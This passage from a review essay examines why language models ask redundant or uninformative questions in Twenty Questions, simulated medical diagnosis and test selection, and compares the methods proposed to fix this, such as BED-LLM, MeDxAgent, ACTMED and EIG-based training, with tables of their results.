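A list like this can make a redundant question look useful. If all 15 people were equally likely, asking whether the person was a woman would seem to have an EIG of 0.57 bits. Its actual EIG is zero, because the first answer had already established this. A model could therefore choose its question carefully from such a list and still ask a redundant one.

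The model had the knowledge to avoid this mistake. In the system that Choudhury and colleagues built, the model checks each proposed name against each earlier answer, and this check removed both women. The model correctly rejected Rosa Parks when it considered her separately, but it failed to apply the same knowledge while producing a list.

The models' beliefs were also too concentrated. In another example, the researchers asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted the first two answers. A handful of people, including Vincent van Gogh, made up most of the replies, although the prompt told the model to choose at random and avoid defaulting to the most famous names. Suppose van Gogh accounts for half the replies, but a hundred people fit equally well. "Is it Vincent van Gogh?" would then appear to have an EIG of 1 bit, when its real EIG is 0.08 bits.

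Choudhury and colleagues measured how much such errors matter by switching off parts of their system. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the hidden item within 20 questions, with 100 items in each category.

| How GPT-4o's questions were chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o simply asked | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Highest EIG, using unchecked hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
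| GPT-4o picked from a list of candidate questions, using checked hypotheses | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Highest EIG, using checked hypotheses | 93% | 86% | 64% |

When the hypotheses were unchecked, choosing questions by EIG was clearly worse for animals and things than letting GPT-4o choose its questions freely. The last row used the same formula, so the worse results came from the beliefs that went into it. Some of the loss may come from worse final guesses rather than worse questions, because a player with a poor list of hypotheses will also guess badly.

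Choudhury and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, two reasons why models handle earlier answers so poorly. First, each answer in such a game provides a different kind of information, which makes the answers harder to combine than a set of similar examples. Second, much of what looks like learning from a prompt may be recognition of a familiar task, which helps little when the hidden item could be anything.

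Results from other games are similar. In Battleship, where a program can identify redundant questions exactly, about one in six of the weaker models' questions were redundant. In Guess My City, models gained much more information per turn when they could see which cities were still possible. But GPT-5 rarely asked redundant questions in Battleship, so this weakness may be less common in current models.

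### Changing course after a failed request

Keeping track also means noticing when a request has failed and trying something else. In the main foresight experiment, the model could see how each earlier request had turned out. Ling found that the next request produced a new fact 42.8% of the time after a request that returned a known fact, and 34.2% of the time after one that matched nothing. The published counts imply a rate of about 60% after a successful request. In 51 of the 181 cases, the model had at least three failures in a row.

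The model reacted to about 80% of these failures by switching to another category, for instance from the patient's history to a laboratory test. Whether this worked depended on the kind of failure:

| What the failed request returned | New fact next time, same category | New fact next time, different category |
|---|---|---|
| A known fact | 17.1% of 41 | 49.7% of 153 |
| Nothing | 65.4% of 26 | 27.6% of 123 |

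A likely explanation is that a repeated fact often means few new facts remain in that category, while a request that matches nothing may only need rewording. If so, the model gave up too soon on many reasonable questions. But the model chose when to switch, so harder cases could also have produced this pattern. Rewording requests for a word-matching program is also a somewhat different skill from questioning a patient, who can say that they don't understand.

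### Failing to foresee the results

To avoid uninformative questions, a model has to predict a question's answer under each hypothesis and then compare the predictions. With the simulated organisms, models had great difficulty making the predictions.

GPT-4o also had trouble comparing questions in Twenty Questions. When it had to pick the most informative question from a list by reasoning about the candidates (the third row of the table for GPT-4o), it did better than when it simply asked a question, but much worse than when a program picked the question with the highest EIG. The program also got its predictions from GPT-4o, by asking it how likely each answer was under one hypothesis at a time. GPT-4o could therefore make useful predictions when asked for each one separately, but didn't use them well when it had to choose between questions by itself.

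The model did much better in hindsight than in foresight, which fits this explanation because in hindsight it didn't have to predict any results. But it would also do better in hindsight if the results were unpredictable. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to ask the model before each request what result it expected under each diagnosis, and then check those predictions, which Ling didn't do.

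The study roughly measured how informative the requests turned out to be by having DeepSeek V3.2 assign probabilities to a fixed list of possible diagnoses at several points. The first three requests lowered the entropy by 0.06 bits on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, while three facts chosen in hindsight lowered it by 0.44 bits. The probability of the true diagnosis rose by 0.075 after the three requests and by 0.298 after the three facts chosen in hindsight.

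These figures are reliable only as averages. When Ling asked for the probabilities again without adding any evidence, the diagnosis with the highest probability changed in 38–53% of cases. This instability also makes it harder to choose questions, because a question that separates the two leading diagnoses may be of little use if the model would name two different ones when asked again.

### Missing knowledge

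A model that has never learned the signs of a disease can't ask about them, so missing knowledge must cause some bad questions. The main hindsight comparison is of little use for estimating how many, because Ling included only cases that the model could diagnose when it had all the facts. This excluded 130 of the original 320 cases (41%), and gaps in the model's knowledge may well have caused many of those failures.

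The comparison does show that being able to diagnose a disease from the complete facts isn't enough to find those facts. The consultations studied by Ravenda and colleagues support a similar conclusion. GPT-6 Luna was the best model when given the full case, but it did better with another model's questions than with its own.

Knowing how to ask may still require knowledge that these tests don't measure. Correctly diagnosing a complete case shows only that the model knows how the findings point to the disease. A model might recognise that a man who can't bend his fingertip has torn a tendon, but not know that doctors should check for this whenever someone injures a finger. A medical textbook organised by disease would teach the first fact more directly than the second.

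### Settling on one hypothesis too early

A model that already strongly favours one explanation may not look for a question that would separate it from the others. This would fit how models in the number game mostly tested numbers that agreed with their current guess, and how one model in the simulated organisms kept naming the wrong gene as the cause.

In the hindsight study, when the model's diagnosis was wrong and a new fact arrived, the next diagnosis was still wrong in 272 of 330 instances. Ling obtained every diagnosis from a fresh copy of the model that hadn't seen the previous one, so these errors aren't further evidence of models sticking to an earlier answer. The new fact must have been too weak, or the model must have misread it.

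Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of commitment inside the model. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. At every step they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes to produce its next word. They took similar hidden states at the same step in all ten runs as a sign that the runs had settled on the same course.

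Questions with more similar hidden states at the fourth step had less variation in how many steps the ten runs took (correlation −0.35). The correlation was stronger in Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65), though the researchers picked the network layer where it was strongest.

The measure can therefore help predict whether repeated runs will behave alike, but not whether they are right. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that Llama nearly always answered correctly and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance.

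The link between hidden states and variation in steps also can't show that a model settled too early. That would require seeing a model ignore evidence that should have changed its course, which Mehta and Datta say their experiments don't directly observe. The runs may have been alike because they had found the same documents. Similarity between the retrieved texts predicted the variation in steps better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and the link with the hidden states disappeared after the researchers accounted for it. There was also no link among the harder questions, where settling too early would presumably matter most.

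In another experiment, Mehta and Datta told the model at the third step to commit to a strategy. Its behaviour varied 28% less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but its accuracy was about the same (90.8% compared with 90.2%). Encouraging commitment did no measurable harm here, but the model answered most of these questions correctly anyway, so it was usually committing to a sound approach.

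These results come from a model searching for documents, and the researchers didn't measure whether its searches were redundant. The results are consistent with early commitment causing bad questions, but they are only weak evidence for it.

### Training that rewards answers over questions

Developers often train and test models on problems that already include all the information needed to solve them. A model that answers such a problem correctly is rewarded immediately, while a question is useful only if someone replies and the model uses the reply well. This kind of training could plausibly produce models that answer too soon and ask poor questions.

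This is a conjecture. Ling, Choudhury and colleagues, and Mehta and Datta all studied models whose training was already complete, so their results can't show what the training contributed. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model, rewarding one for answering complete problems and the other for solving problems that require questions, and compare how many redundant and uninformative questions each asked.

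Choudhury and colleagues describe several attempts by other researchers to train models to ask better questions. If such training works, it shows that rewards can improve a model's questions, but not that the usual rewards made them bad, because the model might never have been trained to ask good ones.

The conjecture also explains some failures better than others. It could easily account for models that never ask anything unless told to, like those Li and colleagues tested in MediQ. It is less clear why rewarding correct answers would make a model propose Rosa Parks after learning that the person is male, since using all the available information matters as much for answering questions as for asking them.

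## What makes models ask more discriminating questions?

If models ask poor questions because they lose track of earlier answers and fail to predict results, researchers can tell them what to consider, use a program to compare possible questions, or train them to ask better ones. The evidence is strongest for using a program, though most of it comes from Twenty Questions. Instructions have brought smaller gains in simulated consultations, and the most natural instruction made diagnosis much worse when the model received it too early.

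### Telling the model to separate its hypotheses

A natural approach is to show the model its own list of hypotheses and tell it to ask a question that would separate them. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,421 medical cases from five public collections. GPT-4o questioned a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. The patient answered only from the case description and said "I don't know" when the description didn't cover the question. After each turn, a separate prompt produced three candidate diagnoses with reasons and confidence scores, and the consultation ended early if any diagnosis reached 95% confidence.

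In the basic version, the prompt for writing questions never included these candidates, and 47.1% of the diagnoses were right. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when the researchers instructed the model to ask for the patient's age and sex first and to plan for the number of turns left. They then added the candidates to the prompt from a certain turn onwards, with an instruction to ask questions that would tell them apart.

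| When the model began to see its candidates | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never | 51.7% |
| Turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% |

The instruction raised accuracy by about one percentage point at best, and lowered it by 17 points when applied from turn 2. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the loss to anchoring, which means building on a weak early guess instead of abandoning it. At turn 2 the model knows little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint, so the true disease may well be missing from its three candidates. The accuracy figures alone can't show how often this happened.

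One of the full system's four other components lists the missing evidence that would best separate the candidates, and the questioner gives those items priority. Adding only this component lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 50.6%, even though the patient said "I don't know" much less often. Sanghvi and colleagues think it steered the questions towards confirming the leading diagnosis, although it was meant to find evidence that discriminates between the candidates.

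The same component was useful in the full system, where removing it lowered the score by 1.9 points. In that system, ten simulated doctors and a medical database also suggested diagnoses, so the component had a more varied list to work from. The last component rewrites the conversation as a case summary before the model makes its diagnosis. It was the only one of the four that helped by itself, and removing it from the full system lowered the score the most, by 3 points. So part of the system's success came from using the answers better, not from asking better questions.

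The researchers also ran the system on two other models without adjusting it. These are averages over the five collections:

| Model | Basic version | Better instructions | Candidates shown from turn 10 | Full system | Whole case given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 52% | 53% | 57% | 67% |
| Grok-4.1 | 52% | 52% | 53% | 54% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 51% | 55% | 55% | 69% |

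Grok-4.1 gained only about two points from the full system. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about three, and showing it its candidates from turn 10 was enough to produce that entire gain. On one collection, which consists of published case reports, both models scored more than five points lower with the full system than with the basic version.

### Leaving the comparison to a program

BED-LLM, the system that Choudhury and colleagues built for Twenty Questions, doesn't rely on the model to judge which question is best. The model supplies hypotheses, questions and predicted answers, and a program compares the questions. Each turn has five steps:

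1. The model lists people, animals or things that fit the answers so far. It writes them as one varied list, because separate requests for a single name keep producing the same few.
2. The model estimates how likely each recorded answer would be for each name. The program drops any name for which one of those answers had a probability below 20%. It keeps earlier names that still fit, aims for at least 15, and treats all the survivors as equally likely.
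3. The model sees the surviving names and proposes 15 questions that would divide them.
4. For every question and every name, the model gives the probability of each answer. The program uses these to calculate each question's EIG.
5. The program asks the question with the highest EIG and records the answer.

Suppose the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century, and the remaining names are Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley. One candidate question is "Is this person European?" Say the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for Laurie, 0.90 for Banksy (who has never confirmed his identity), and 0.01 for each of the other three.

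The average probability of "yes" is 0.384, so the answer has an entropy of 0.96 bits. If the person's identity were known, the entropy would be 0.47 bits for Banksy and 0.08 for each of the others, an average of 0.16. The EIG is 0.96 − 0.16, or 0.80 bits.

The paper's own illustration gives the same 0.80 bits, while "Is this person an artist?" scores only 0.15. Asking whether he was born in Antarctica or in the 19th century scores about zero, because the answer is "no" for every name.

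If the reply is "yes", the program drops Obama, Irwin and Presley, and the model looks for more names like Laurie and Banksy. If the reply is "no", it drops Laurie and Banksy. A single mistaken reply can exclude the right person for the rest of the game, because the program checks every later list against that reply. The Battleship program, by contrast, only lowered the weight of boards that conflicted with a reply. Choudhury and colleagues found that BED-LLM still kept its advantage when a different model gave the answers, so it can tolerate some disagreement between the model that asks and the model that answers.

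### Why the answers are easier to trust

Expected information gain (EIG) can be calculated from uncertainty about the hypothesis or about the answer. Both versions need some probabilities taken directly from the model, and BED-LLM takes the answer probabilities.

A yes/no question has only two answers, and the program can read the model's probability for each directly. For hypotheses, it would need a sensible probability for every possible target, and the model gives far too much probability to a few famous people. The problem is worse if each hypothesis is a paragraph of text, because two paragraphs can describe the same thing in different words, which mixes uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the facts.

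BED-LLM therefore uses the model's list of names but ignores the probability the model assigns to each one. That suits a guessing game, but the method would need realistic starting probabilities for diagnosis, because a common infection and a very rare disease are not equally likely.

The model also predicts each answer without seeing the conversation. For example, given only that the person is Hugh Laurie, the model just has to predict whether he is European. Including the earlier questions and answers in the prompt lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons.

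### How much the program adds

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. They report that BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average over simply telling the model to ask good questions. The success rate more than doubled in over half the set-ups and never fell. (The 18 results in their main table average about 40 points, so the published figure may also include games in which a different model answered.)

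The next table averages those 18 results for each way of choosing questions. The times show how long one model, Qwen2.5-72B, took to play all 100 animal games.

| How the system chose each question | Average success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The model simply asked | 30% | 26 minutes |
| The model reasoned in writing, then asked | 40% | 35 minutes |
| The model picked from a list, with checked hypotheses in view | 39% | 45 minutes |
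| Most even split of checked hypotheses | 55% | 2 hours 31 minutes |
| Least predictable answer, checked hypotheses | 58% | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| EIG from probabilities of answers, unchecked hypotheses | 27% | 3 hours 11 minutes |
| EIG from probabilities of hypotheses | 42% | 41 hours 14 minutes |
| BED-LLM | 71% | 2 hours 29 minutes |

Much of the improvement doesn't need expected information gain (EIG). Checking the hypotheses and splitting them as evenly as possible raised success from 30% to 55%. Subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the hypothesis were known accounted for most of the remaining rise to 71%. This subtraction takes no extra time because the program already has the predictions it needs. Using the probabilities of hypotheses instead was less successful and about 17 times slower.

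BED-LLM took 5.6 times as long as asking the model directly, which could matter to a company with millions of users but seems acceptable for a difficult diagnosis. A short list of hypotheses may be enough, since in one game the program ranked five questions in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85.

Better questions matter most when a model can ask only a few. When Qwen2.5-72B could ask up to 50 questions, the other methods partly caught up, because a model with that many questions can solve the easier games even if the questions are mediocre.

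BED-LLM's advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions when the target was less definite. In one such test, the model had five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films, and then recommended ten films. The simulated user rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those of a model that simply asked questions. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement in this test.

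### Looking further ahead, or measuring uncertainty differently

Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, plans further ahead than BED-LLM. For each candidate question, it builds a small tree of possible answers, follow-up questions and their possible answers. It then adds up the information gained along the tree's branches and asks the candidate question with the highest total.

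According to Choudhury and colleagues, Uncertainty of Thoughts needs a limited list of hypotheses and assumes that each hypothesis fixes the answer to every question. If the hypotheses are people, the method would assign each person a definite preference between thrash metal and death metal, even though the model's answers are only guesses. A question about that preference could then look as useful as one about whether the person is European.

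Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, went back to choosing one question at a time but changed how the program measures uncertainty. They found that the entropy calculated from a model's raw probabilities barely changed during a game of Twenty Questions, even as the answers came in, so a program that relies on it can hardly distinguish useful questions from useless ones.

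Their method measures uncertainty by counting the answers that are still plausible. The model scores every animal on the list, and the program keeps those that score above a threshold. The program sets the threshold using practice games, so that the animals it keeps include the right one in, say, 90% of those games. If the model is overconfident, the right animal often scores low in the practice games, so the program sets a lower threshold and keeps more animals.

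The program asks the question that should leave the fewest animals on average. Cutting eight animals to two is roughly like reducing the entropy from 3 bits to 1. The paper uses a mathematical upper limit on the entropy for a given average number of plausible answers.

They compared the methods using Llama-3.1-8B and 20 common animals:

| Method | Answers allowed | Correct | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
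| Uncertainty of Thoughts | Yes/no | 57% | 13.6 |
| Entropy, one question ahead | Yes/no | 31% | 11.4 |
| Number of plausible answers | Yes/no | 37% | 11.9 |
| Entropy, one question ahead | Free text | 65% | 10.0 |
| Number of plausible answers | Free text | 83% | 10.6 |

With yes/no answers, planning ahead worked best, though it also used more questions. Allowing free text raised accuracy more than either planning or the new measure did, by 34 points with entropy and 46 with the number of plausible answers. This agrees with GuessingGame, where models did far better once they had to ask open questions. Uncertainty of Thoughts handles only yes/no answers, so the comparison didn't test planning with free text. The test was also small, and the results for Uncertainty of Thoughts varied considerably between runs.

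The new measure needs practice cases with known answers to set its threshold. On MediQ's medical cases, choosing questions with it worked better than choosing them with entropy in internal medicine and paediatrics, but not in neurology. Chan and colleagues had only 36 neurology cases for setting the threshold, and the program kept the right answer among its candidates less often than they intended.

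This medical test was also easier than a real consultation. The researchers turned each fact in a patient's record into a question, so every question had an answer. The model then chose among four diagnoses or other options, one of which was always right.

### Imagining the result of a medical test

A medical test can return any of a wide range of numbers. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes ACTMED, a system that handles this by having a language model generate several plausible values for each available test, based on what doctors know about the patient. The model then estimates the probability of the disease given each value. ACTMED recommends the test that would change this probability most on average, a doctor carries it out, and the process repeats with the real result.

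In one hepatitis C case, the expected change was largest for AST, a liver enzyme, at 0.316, compared with 0.172 for ALT, another liver enzyme. After the AST result came back, the expected change for ALT fell to 0.014, and no remaining test scored above 0.028. The AST result had apparently settled the question for the model, so the other tests would have added almost nothing.

The system measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the fall in entropy. The two would have the same average if the probabilities were consistent, but a language model's may not be. Suppose the model gives a patient a 5% chance of having a disease, and half the imagined results of a test raise it to 50% while the other half lower it to zero. The entropy would rise from 0.29 bits to an average of 0.50, so the test would seem to make the diagnosis less certain. The average divergence is 0.64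 bits, which reflects that the result could change the diagnosis.

These imagined results aren't consistent with the 5% estimate, because the average of 50% and zero is 25%. If only one imagined result in ten raised the chance to 50%, the average would be 5% and both measures would give 0.19 bits. Using the divergence therefore avoids one bad choice but can greatly overstate how informative a test is.

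Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on records from about 1,000 patients, with a limit of three tests per patient. For hepatitis C and diabetes, ACTMED was more accurate than letting the model choose the tests. The model tended to pick the tests most useful for patients in general and adapted little to the individual. For chronic kidney disease, a few standard tests settle most cases, and nearly every method did well.

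ACTMED with three tests did better on both hepatitis C and diabetes than the same models given every test result. This suggests that irrelevant results can mislead the models, so part of ACTMED's advantage may come from leaving those results out.

The system can also stop early when no test is likely to change its estimate enough to matter. With the strictest setting in the main results, GPT-4o ordered an average of 2.3 tests for hepatitis C, 1.7 for diabetes and 1.0 for kidney disease. Three doctors and two senior medical students reviewed 30 of the simulated diagnoses and judged both the choice of test and the resulting change in probability reasonable in 94.5% of their assessments.

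But ACTMED assesses one disease at a time, and only whether the patient has it. A raised liver enzyme makes hepatitis C more likely, along with several other liver diseases. The test would get a high score even if it did nothing to separate hepatitis C from those diseases. Heuer's example of a high temperature shows the same problem.

### Comparing hypotheses in pairs

In *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation*, Perets, Vainberg and colleagues (2026) compare hypotheses directly. They had a language model predict in advance, for each of 25 clinical features of inflammatory bowel disease, such as a symptom or a complication, whether the activity of each of 216 genes would go up or down and which genes would change together. A program then used these predictions to decide which gene to measure next.

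The program treats any two features as rivals and looks for genes on which their predictions differ. A gene that both features are predicted to raise by the same amount can't distinguish between them, however closely it is linked to the disease.

The 25 features form 300 pairs, too many for the program to examine equally. Its task is to find the five features that best fit the patient, so it concentrates on pairs near the boundary between fifth and sixth place. The order of two features matters little if both will be in the top five anyway. If the task were to find a single diagnosis, the boundary would lie between the two leading candidates, and the program would concentrate on separating those.

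The rule worked well when judged against the order the program would reach after seeing all 216 measurements. After 150 measurements, the program had 86.4% of the pairs in that order, compared with 75.9% when it measured genes at random.

Perets and colleagues also compared the program's verdicts with doctors' assessments on a simpler task, deciding whether a patient had a given condition. After ten measurements chosen at random, the most accurate scoring method matched the doctors' assessments 70% of the time. Choosing the measurements carefully didn't improve on this. After 50 measurements, agreement was 73% with random choice and about 66% with careful choice. With all 216, it was 65%.

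Yet the same careful choices helped the program reach its own final conclusion much sooner. After ten measurements, its conclusion matched the final one in about 84% of cases, compared with 53% when measurements were chosen at random. If the beliefs behind an EIG calculation are wrong, asking the question it ranks highest mostly leads to the wrong conclusion faster.

The researchers also gave a language model the same information about genes and had it make the decision. It was right in 24–38% of cases until it had every measurement, and they take the gap as evidence that language models plan badly. But a coin toss would get half of these yes/no decisions right, so poor planning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

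### Training the model to ask

All these programs have to repeat their calculations for every question, whereas a trained model could ask a good question directly, without that extra computation.

In 2024, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi used expected information gain (EIG) to train Llama 2, an early open-weight model. They had the model write several questions at the same point in a game of Twenty Questions, then paired high-EIG questions with low-EIG ones. They trained it on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the high-EIG question in each pair and less likely to write the other. The trained model asked more informative questions, including about kinds of things that hadn't appeared in its training.

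Choudhury and colleagues point out that this scoring, too, assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer to a question. Training on these scores could therefore reward questions that seem to separate the hypotheses but whose answers nobody could predict, even knowing which hypothesis was true. A better estimate of EIG should give better training pairs, though Choudhury and colleagues didn't test this.

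Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2024) instead rewarded models for reaching the right answer quickly, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. This doesn't require a list of hypotheses or any probabilities. But it credits every question in a short, lucky game, and gives an excellent question no credit if the model then guesses wrong. These errors may take many games to average out.

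Doctor-R1, a medical model from 2025, learned from simulated consultations in a similar way. Its training rewarded medical decisions separately from how the model conducted the inquiry, so a good question could be recognised even when the diagnosis was wrong. But the inquiry reward also covers communication, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the questions separated the diagnoses better.

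Training sometimes carries over to new tasks. Models that learned to choose better tests in the number game also improved on the puzzle with the machine, although the smaller model's gain could have been chance. Paprika training made no clear difference in Guess My City. We can't infer much from either result about medicine or troubleshooting, where a model also needs to know which facts separate one cause from another.

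### Do stronger models still benefit?

BED-LLM tested six models of the GPT-4o generation, none of them a reasoning model. Written reasoning alone raised GPT-4o's success rate by 15 to 18 points in Twenty Questions but hardly helped Llama-3.3-70B. Models that reason well before they ask may therefore get some of the benefit without a program. In Battleship, choosing questions by EIG made even GPT-5's questions more informative but didn't significantly improve its play.

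The medical results also suggest that stronger models gain less. Sanghvi and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one on the earlier system's own cases. Their system scored 20 points higher with GPT-4o, but only 6 points higher with o4-mini and 9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are both reasoning models.

A stronger model also makes the calculation more accurate. ACTMED relies on the model to imagine realistic results, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues found that simpler models couldn't do this. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the BED-LLM tests, improved from 8% to 63% on animals but only from 10% to 26% on things. The things range from plants and clothes to mythical creatures, and are probably harder for a small model to describe accurately.

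A program should therefore help most when a model can predict answers well but compares questions badly, as GPT-4o did. It is unclear whether the same is true of the best models of 2026, because these studies mostly tested older ones.

### When the true answer isn't on the list

Most of these methods can only choose among the hypotheses they have. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, the right animal was always on the list. If it hadn't been, the program could have narrowed 20 wrong animals down to one and stopped as though that one were correct. Practice games wouldn't prevent this unless their lists sometimes left out the right animal.

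BED-LLM is partly protected against a list of wrong names because the model suggests new ones as the game goes on. If only one name passes the checks, the program asks whether it is the answer. If the reply is "no", the program records it and the model has to suggest other names. Until then, the program may ask several questions to separate names that are all wrong.

ACTMED estimates each disease's probability separately, so in principle every estimate could be low. A doctor could take this as a sign that the patient has something else. The researchers tested only one disease at a time, so they didn't find out whether the estimates would all be low for such a patient.

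Murphy's program, the Model Discovery Agent, deals with the problem most directly. Each hypothesis is a small mathematical model, such as an equation for the speed of a chemical reaction. The program can run every hypothesis, so it doesn't need a language model to guess what an experiment would show. It chooses experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results, then gives more weight to those that predicted the actual result well.

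When even the best hypothesis fits the data badly, GPT-5.6-Luna proposes new equations, often by changing existing ones. The program tests them on all the data so far and keeps the best.

Asking for new equations doesn't guarantee finding the right one. Murphy gives three examples in which the program had 15 experiments to find how a reaction's speed depends on seven conditions, such as temperature and the concentrations of the chemicals. In the simplest, it found the right equation. In the second, it added some unnecessary terms to the right equation but still predicted the speed accurately.

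In the third reaction, the true speed keeps rising as the concentration of one chemical increases, but the program settled on an equation in which the speed eventually levels off. The program's error was 0.115, more than twice the limit for a pass. A rival system that fitted a simpler kind of equation passed easily, with an error of 0.018, but failed badly on the second reaction.
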